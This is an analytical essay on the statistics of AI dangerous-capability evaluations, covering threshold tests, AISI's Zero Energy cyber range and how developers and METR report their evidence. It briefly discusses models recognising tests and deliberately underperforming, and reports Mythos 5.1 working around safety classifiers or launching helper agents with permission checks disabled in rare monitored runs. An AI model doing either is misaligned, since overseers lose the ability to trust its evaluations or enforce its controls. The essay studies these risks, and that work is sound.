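Pooling can hide the dangerous capability a test is meant to detect. If the threshold in the example is 75%, the family's raw score is above it and the pooled estimate is below. The pooled estimate is the better guess if the families resemble each other. But if the agent is unusually good at one kind of task, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on that kind, the other families are poor predictors of its score and pooling gives too little weight to real evidence of danger. With only a few families, the data also can't determine T well, so the evaluator's starting assumptions have a large effect on the pooled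 estimate. For a threshold decision, it is safer to report both the pooled and unpooled bounds.

### The benchmark and the tasks it stands for

The verdict can also depend on what the threshold refers to. In the opening example, with two thirds of the variance coming from runs, a claim about those 50 tasks alone has a standard error of 5.7 points after one run per task. L is then 51%, so the agent has crossed a 50% threshold for this benchmark. For similar tasks in general, L is 49% and the result is unresolved. A safety policy that sets the threshold at "50% on the benchmark" is easier to apply than one that sets it at "50% on attacks of this kind", but the second is closer to what people worry about.

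Generalising from a benchmark also assumes that its tasks are a fair sample of real tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solves one kind of task 20% of the time and another kind 80% of the time. If the first kind makes up three quarters of real tasks, the true success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the measured rate would approach 50% rather than 35% as the evaluator added runs.

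Whether an agent crosses a threshold also depends on the number of attempts. The same agent has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts at a random task, so it is well above a 50% threshold for five attempts, though well below that threshold for a single attempt.

Old benchmarks can become unrepresentative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model would therefore exceed a danger threshold of 50% only on the original version. The older vulnerabilities may be easier, or the model's training data may have included information about them. More runs on either version would not show which explanation is right.

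### Repeated looks

Developers test models several times during training, and each test is another chance of error. If ten checkpoints are all exactly at the threshold and each is tested on new tasks, tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of wrongly finding that at least one has crossed it. False clearances are more worrying. If a developer is allowed to repeat a failed clearance test until the model passes, a model at the threshold has up to a 23% chance of being cleared within five tries.

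Adding runs to one sample and checking after each batch causes a similar problem. Ten equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test to about 19%. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by using a test that stays valid no matter when they stop.

One such test works like a bet against the claim that the agent is at or below 50%:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
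2. After each success, multiply the stake by 1.2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.8.
3. Declare a crossing if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 50%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. In both cases, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and stop at any point while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

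The multipliers suit an agent with a true rate of 60%, since they are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. Evaluators have to choose them in advance, and a poor choice makes the test slower but not invalid. After 30 successes in 50 runs, the stake is 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ = 2.7, far short of 20. At a steady 60%, it would take about 150 runs to reach 20, while a test of fixed size would need about 80. The freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the data required in this case.

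The bet can continue across checkpoints if each run uses a newly drawn task. Reaching 20 is then evidence that at least one checkpoint was above the threshold. The reverse bet, which grows with failures, can show only that at least one checkpoint was below it. The final model may have risen above the threshold after another month of training, so a claim that it is below needs evidence from its own runs.

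### Certification with an imperfect judge

Some thresholds concern conduct, such as a rule that an agent may take forbidden actions in at most 5% of runs. When an AI judge decides which actions count, its errors affect the bound on that rate. As Kaplan notes, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed how to calibrate an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

The basic correction is older. Let q be the share of runs that the judge flags, t the share of real failures it catches and f the share of good runs it flags by mistake. The true failure rate is

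p = (q − f)/(t − f).

Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 runs. If we treat the judge as perfect, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.0%, so the agent appears to meet the 5% limit. People then label some runs and find that the judge catches 70 of 100 real failures and flags 2 of 200 good runs. The corrected estimate is 0.02/0.69 = 2.9%, slightly below the original 3%, but the judge's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f are now uncertain too.

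A simple, cautious way to include this uncertainty is to split the 5% error rate equally among the three quantities. The upper bound on q is then 4.4%, and the lower bounds on t and f are 59% and 0.1%. Putting these into the formula gives an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, so the evaluator can't certify the agent. With unlimited labelled runs and the same judge error rates, the bound would be 4.4%, and the agent would pass. Finding 100 real failures to label is the hardest part when failures are rare. The calculation also assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to the new agent.

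### Errors that more data make worse

Suppose the danger threshold is solving 50% of tasks, and an agent solves 40% in the evaluator's harness but would solve 55% in a better one. The agent has crossed the threshold, but with 50 tasks, the evaluator wrongly concludes that it is below the threshold 34% of the time. With 500 tasks, the evaluator makes this mistake 99.8% of the time.

Weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities but not create them, so a genuine success remains valid even if the harness was poor. A verdict of "not crossed", however, needs a separate argument that better elicitation could not have drawn much more out of the model.

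A safety test that uses only a model's default setting can miss the effects of harmful training. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice with different shares of harmful content. When the models reasoned before answering, as they do by default, those trained on up to three quarters harmful advice could not be distinguished by their behaviour from a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

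Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that would solve 70% of tasks, but recognises 60% of them as tests and deliberately fails those, scores 28%. Kaplan checked whether the questions that looked most like tests gave different results and found no sign of this, but could not rule the problem out. Kaplan also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, which was a reasonable use of the third verdict. Researchers have reduced such behaviour in one specially trained model by adjusting its internal activity, but most outside evaluators lack the access this requires.

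The last gap is between the benchmark and the harm. Koessler and colleagues describe capability thresholds as proxies for risk, which developers use because estimates of risk itself, such as the added probability of a large cyberattack, are still very unreliable. The researchers recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to set the capability threshold, and relying mainly on that threshold for decisions. This gives developers a reason for choosing a particular threshold, but they must still judge whether 50% on a benchmark corresponds to the acceptable risk. That judgement depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

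### How large a safety margin should be

To allow for errors they cannot measure, evaluators can act before a score reaches the threshold. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower scores by unknown amounts, and outsiders may find better methods after a model's release, so a large margin is preferable. If better elicitation might add 20 points, the evaluator should require U to be below 30% instead of 50%. With 50 tasks, an agent then passes only if it solves nine or fewer. An agent that truly solves 20% in the evaluator's harness would pass only 44% of the time.

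The objection is that a wide margin may catch every new model, and a test with only one possible result carries no information. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by

P(alarm, given a crossing)/P(alarm, given no crossing).

If every model sets off the alarm, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change.

This is a good argument against paying for the test, but a weaker one against applying the safeguards. When safeguards are cheap and missing a threshold crossing would be very harmful, applying them to every new model can be the right policy, and the developer can spend the testing budget elsewhere. When safeguards are expensive, the evaluator needs a harder test or a better-justified margin. Running the same tasks with ordinary and intensive elicitation would show how many points the extra effort adds, at least for the methods tried.

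Two limits can also work better than one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear regulators, who treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For AI, a cheap test with a wide margin could clear the weakest models, and models between the two limits could go on to a more expensive test.

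### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a way into a network that has passed a security review and contains no planted route. The models began with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They were asked to recover the stored password hash of an administrator in the research division and received no other guidance.

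Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. After n successes in n runs, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs counted | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 | 76% |
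| GPT-6 Astra, unfinished run counted as a failure, 11 of 12 | 66% |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out such a run is fair if the fault was equally likely to stop a run that would have succeeded and one that would have failed. But longer runs are exposed to faults for longer, and a struggling agent tends to run longer. Even GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours. Counting the stopped run as a failure gives the most pessimistic figure, 66%, which is still above a threshold of 50%.

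AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Even three failures would be enough to show a difference from 12 successes (p = 1/455, or 0.002). They would not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was incapable, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

All these bounds concern repeated attacks on one network, Zero Energy. If it were a random draw from hardened company networks, solving it would give a lower bound of only 5% on the share of such networks that the model can break into. More runs on Zero Energy would be cheap, at a median of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 29 successes in a row would raise the bound for that network to 90%. But a claim about hardened company networks in general requires tests on more networks, and AISI's sample is only this one, which took five months to build.

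Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it did not work well in the simulation. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so exploiting the fault is evidence of a skill useful to an attacker. It is weaker evidence that the models could have defeated the network as designed. Only repeating the test with the router fixed could show how much the fault mattered.

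Other conditions probably lowered the models' success rates. AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The network was also small, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring capability, but the success rates therefore do not apply to the public versions.

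Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, had reached a more reassuring result. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible, because the targets differed and the router fault removed one of Zero Energy's layers of defence. Neither finding settles how the model would perform against other hardened targets, since Irregular's failed attacks set no upper limit on its ability and AISI's successes don't show that every such target would fall. A developer that has to show its model is below OpenAI's "Critical" level cannot defend a verdict of "not crossed" after Zero Energy. A regulator that has to prove a crossing has strong evidence that the model can plan new attacks from a general goal, but the router fault leaves room for dispute about whether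 the target counted as "hardened".

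## How laboratories and evaluators report their evidence

AI developers publish most of their evidence about dangerous capabilities in system cards, which come out with each new model, and in periodic risk reports. To check a verdict on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a reader needs the number of tasks and runs, bounds on the score, and a threshold precise enough to compare with those bounds. Current documents supply this information unevenly, and several important verdicts are based mainly on expert judgement or forecasts.

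### What current documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the main biology results from the system card for the next model. The table also draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's report about the older Gemini 3 Pro, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures from METR's assessment.

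| Item | What the document gives | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 older and 13 newer cyberattack challenges | Google DeepMind, cybersecurity results |
| Runs per task | 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty | Google DeepMind, cybersecurity results |
| People | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Mythos 5.2 card, section 2.2, in Mowshowitz |
| Uncertainty | Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 | METR's assessment, in Bot Mutiny |
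| Difference between two models | Mythos 5.1 slightly below Mythos 5 in factual accuracy, "within error bars" | Anthropic, page 4 |
| Other developers' models | Scores mostly from those developers or public leaderboards | Anthropic, page 12 |
| Comparison with people | Mythos 5.1 "well below" Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Anthropic, page 2 |
| Threshold | Functionally replacing rare expert talent | Anthropic, page 2 |
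| Tests behind each verdict | Listed separately from informational tests | OpenAI, contents list |

When a report says two models' scores are "within error bars", it may mean that the scores' confidence intervals overlap or that the interval for their difference includes zero. By Wang's rule of thumb, when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the paired difference is often close to that of a single score. A gap of three standard errors would then be significant even though the two 95% intervals overlap, since each extends almost two standard errors towards the other. Readers therefore need to know which meaning is intended.

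Using other developers' published scores saves money, but leaderboard totals can't be paired by task, and they may come from different harnesses and machines. A memory limit alone moved one Claude model's score by 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A lead of a few points over a rival's published score is therefore weak evidence, even if its standard error is small.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, or started helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught. If monitoring caught half of all cases, the true rate would be twice the reported rate.

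OpenAI separately lists the tests behind each verdict, which makes it harder to rely on whichever results look best, provided that it drew up the list before seeing the results. Later changes to the tests also matter. The change log for the earlier GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI, 2026) has a 22 September entry about updated alignment tests, and an appendix gives the model's results on the new versions.

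One manipulation test shows why developers should decide beforehand how they will interpret a score. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are sound, and it is reasonable to treat high and low scores differently, since a low score on an easy test can show that a model is weak while a high score proves little. But developers should commit in advance to following a high score with a harder test, so that they can't explain away any result they dislike.

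### A biology verdict based on expert judgement

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It then made the same judgment about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2.

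The evidence for Mythos 5.2 included an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Participants had 16 hours to write research reports using the model. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, and no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, this implies a speed-up of about 7.5 times. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other, 14 did.

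Those shares have exact 95% intervals of 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%, and the intervals should be wider if teammates influenced each other's answers. A bigger problem than sampling error is that the participants and graders were guessing what would have happened without the model. A control group with the same task and time limit would measure that.

The feasibility scores are more directly relevant to CB-2, but they don't settle the verdict either. Even if 32 separate reports all scored 3 or lower, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attempts that would score higher would be 9%. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Anthropic's verdict, asks what number would have changed it. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is close to the threshold. Anthropic draws a qualitative conclusion that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what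 is new and which technical details matter.

### Cyber verdicts at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI assigned its newer models higher levels of cyber capability during 2026. It treated its three GPT-5.6 models as "High", one level below "Critical". For GPT-6 Astra, it first said it could not rule out "Critical". It then concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that the model had reached that level, and described stronger protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are also rated "Critical".

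OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Readers need the number of systems attacked and the number breached to assess the word "many". In Irregular's outside test, the model had no success against fully hardened targets, and AISI's Zero Energy result came three months after OpenAI reached its conclusion. OpenAI therefore credited the model with more capability than Irregular's test had shown, and that conclusion required more safeguards.

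On AI self-improvement, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Two models can receive different ratings without differing much. Suppose the threshold were 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and Astra solved 60 and Sol 49. Astra's lower confidence bound would be 52%, above the threshold. Sol's upper bound would be 57%, so its result would be unresolved, which a rating of either "High" or "below High" can't show. The 11-point gap between the models would be only 1.6 standard errors if their results weren't paired by task.

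Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, made under an earlier version of the framework, relied more on measurement than Anthropic's biology verdict did. The model completed none of the 13 challenges that simulated entire attacks. If these were a random sample of such attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share it could complete would be 21%.

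That decision relied partly on judgement. Experts chose to count the two shortcut solutions as successes, and Google DeepMind had to decide whether failure in 13 simulations put the model below a threshold that concerns real attacks.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, and the company has used a twofold acceleration as the benchmark in assessing it. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk from automated research was low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

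Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research on how badly people judge the effect of AI on their own work. If 20 employees estimated their speed-up and their answers averaged 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error would be 0.22. The 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.2, too wide to show whether the true average is above two. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would require about 380 employees, and would not remove any error they all share.

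Speed can also be the wrong quantity to measure. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguishes how much faster people finish tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes. For example, an engineer might spend seven hours on ordinary work and one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken nine hours by hand. The engineer has done sixteen hours of work in eight, a twofold speed-up. But if the engineer would never have built the dashboard without AI, the gain in value may be small. Speed-up can also understate the gain in value, when AI makes more valuable tasks possible.

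Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to the threshold or so uncertain.

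METR also reviewed that report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

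METR's main estimate compares two growth rates on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Let b₁ be the recent growth rate and b₀ the earlier one. If their errors are independent, the squared relative standard error of the ratio b₁/b₀ is approximately

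(SE(b₁)/b₁)² + (SE(b₀)/b₀)².

Relative errors of 11% in each rate would give an error of about 16% in the ratio, roughly what the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies. The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one, so an unusually slow stretch before October 2025 would make later progress look like acceleration. METR lists this among the reasons the true figure could be lower.

The choice of analysis adds uncertainty that the interval does not show. Across reasonable alternatives, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,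 notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

This evidence does not settle whether the growth ratio exceeds a threshold of exactly two. If all growth ratios seemed about equally likely beforehand, METR's interval implies a roughly 40 to 55% probability that the ratio exceeds two, depending on how one treats the interval's asymmetry. Under the rule in the previous section, Anthropic should then add safeguards whenever a false alarm would be less than half as bad as a missed crossing.

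The definition of the threshold could also change the answer. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If only AI's contribution counts, the factor is about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

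In the Mythos 5.2 system card, published on 9 November, Anthropic did not declare that it had crossed its threshold for accelerated AI progress. Mowshowitz objected strongly, given METR's estimate from a few days earlier. On 10 November, Anthropic then announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on the speed-up it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis.

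Acting on an expectation is sensible here because it would take a long time to collect data precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2. But outsiders can test an expectation only if they know the forecast behind it, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

### The redacted evidence

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

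Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

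Mowshowitz infers that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. That may be true, but the unpublished evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

Readers therefore depend on the judgement of one group of evaluators. A confidence interval doesn't account for the chance that another group would have interpreted the same material differently, just as an interval based on one AI judge's scores leaves out disagreement between judges. A second team with the same access could reveal some of that variation without publishing confidential material.

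Bot Mutiny summarises several facts METR disclosed that bear on its independence. One METR team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. These facts don't show that the estimate is wrong, but readers who cannot examine the evidence themselves need to know them.

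### Outside tests before a release

Evaluators who test a model before its release usually see much less. METR (2026) had API access to Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this conclusion primarily on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. A standard error from a single task cannot cover verifiable tasks in general, so METR relied on judgement and on the developer's own information to generalise from that task to the others.

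METR wrote the first draft of that summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary is therefore less independent than one the developer could not edit, but METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the page.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a tight schedule, set out in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio completed its report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November.

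Even so, the test revealed a fault in time for OpenAI to correct it. An early version without the external safety filters rarely refused requests to help evade screening intended to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. A change this large takes few runs to establish. If one version refused one of ten requests and the next refused all ten, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.0001.

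SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, but no distinct step change. The second finding requires more data than the first, and an upper bound on the improvement that the test could have missed.

### Reporting standards and audits

Several organisations have tried to make such reports easier to check. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to describe any human baseline in detail. For an exercise like Anthropic's, this would show whether the participants resemble the people the threshold concerns. The baseline also has to match the claim, because results from experts who used the model cannot show what experts achieve without it.

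NIST's 2026 report on statistical models helps with a different omission by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. A developer could resolve much of the ambiguity in its error bars by stating which of the two they describe. But NIST is not a regulator, and developers are free to ignore both documents.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compares what developers disclose. In July 2025 it described Anthropic's chemical and biological tests of Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with human and AI baselines and at least ten evaluations. It rated Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and found no such tests for DeepSeek R1. Its November 2025 comparison also recorded details such as the tools the model could use and the baselines for its performance.

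Developers score well in comparisons like these by disclosing more, which is necessary but doesn't establish that a verdict is right. A developer can report ten evaluations with human baselines and still have too few runs to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR goes further and assesses whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviews also show how much an auditor's access matters. METR notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evaluations, monitoring and survey results, and that Anthropic had shared only some of these with it. METR found the factor of 1.97 by reading the private version of the August report.

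### When a short report is justified

Secrecy, cost, speed and results far from the threshold each justify leaving out only some statistical detail. Lack of space is a weaker reason, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card has about 10 pages on automated AI research, 27 on the model's welfare and 40 on its general capabilities.

Anthropic gave secrecy as the reason for its redactions, which is convincing for estimates of algorithmic progress, since these could help a competitor. Similarly, publishing the questions from a biology test could help an attacker. Publishing the number of tasks, the runs per task and the standard error would give either of them almost no help, and a developer can do this while keeping the tasks private.

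Tests with people are expensive because they take so much time. If all participants used their full 16 hours, Anthropic's two scenarios took 512 hours of their time. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's work. Better designs would make a controlled trial less expensive. For example, adjusting for an earlier test of skill would nearly halve the number of participants required if its correlation with the final scores were 0.7. Repeating automated tests can be much cheaper. At the median cost per run, 29 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost less than $5,000. Calculating a standard error from runs that a developer has already made takes almost no extra work, so a developer with a limited budget can still report an interval, even if it is wide.

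A release deadline limits the number of long runs and the time for human trials. But agents can attempt many tasks in parallel, and evaluators sometimes work well before the deadline. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. A developer that runs out of time can publish a first result, state its uncertainty, and add later results, as OpenAI can do with its change log.

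Brief reporting is easiest to justify when a result is far from the threshold. If a model solves 2 of 50 independent tasks and the threshold is 50%, the exact upper bound is 12%, and further analysis of sampling error would not change the verdict. One sentence could give the score, the bound, the threshold and how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's best performance. If Anthropic had reported its factor of 1.97 this way, against a threshold of two, readers would have seen that the result was unresolved.
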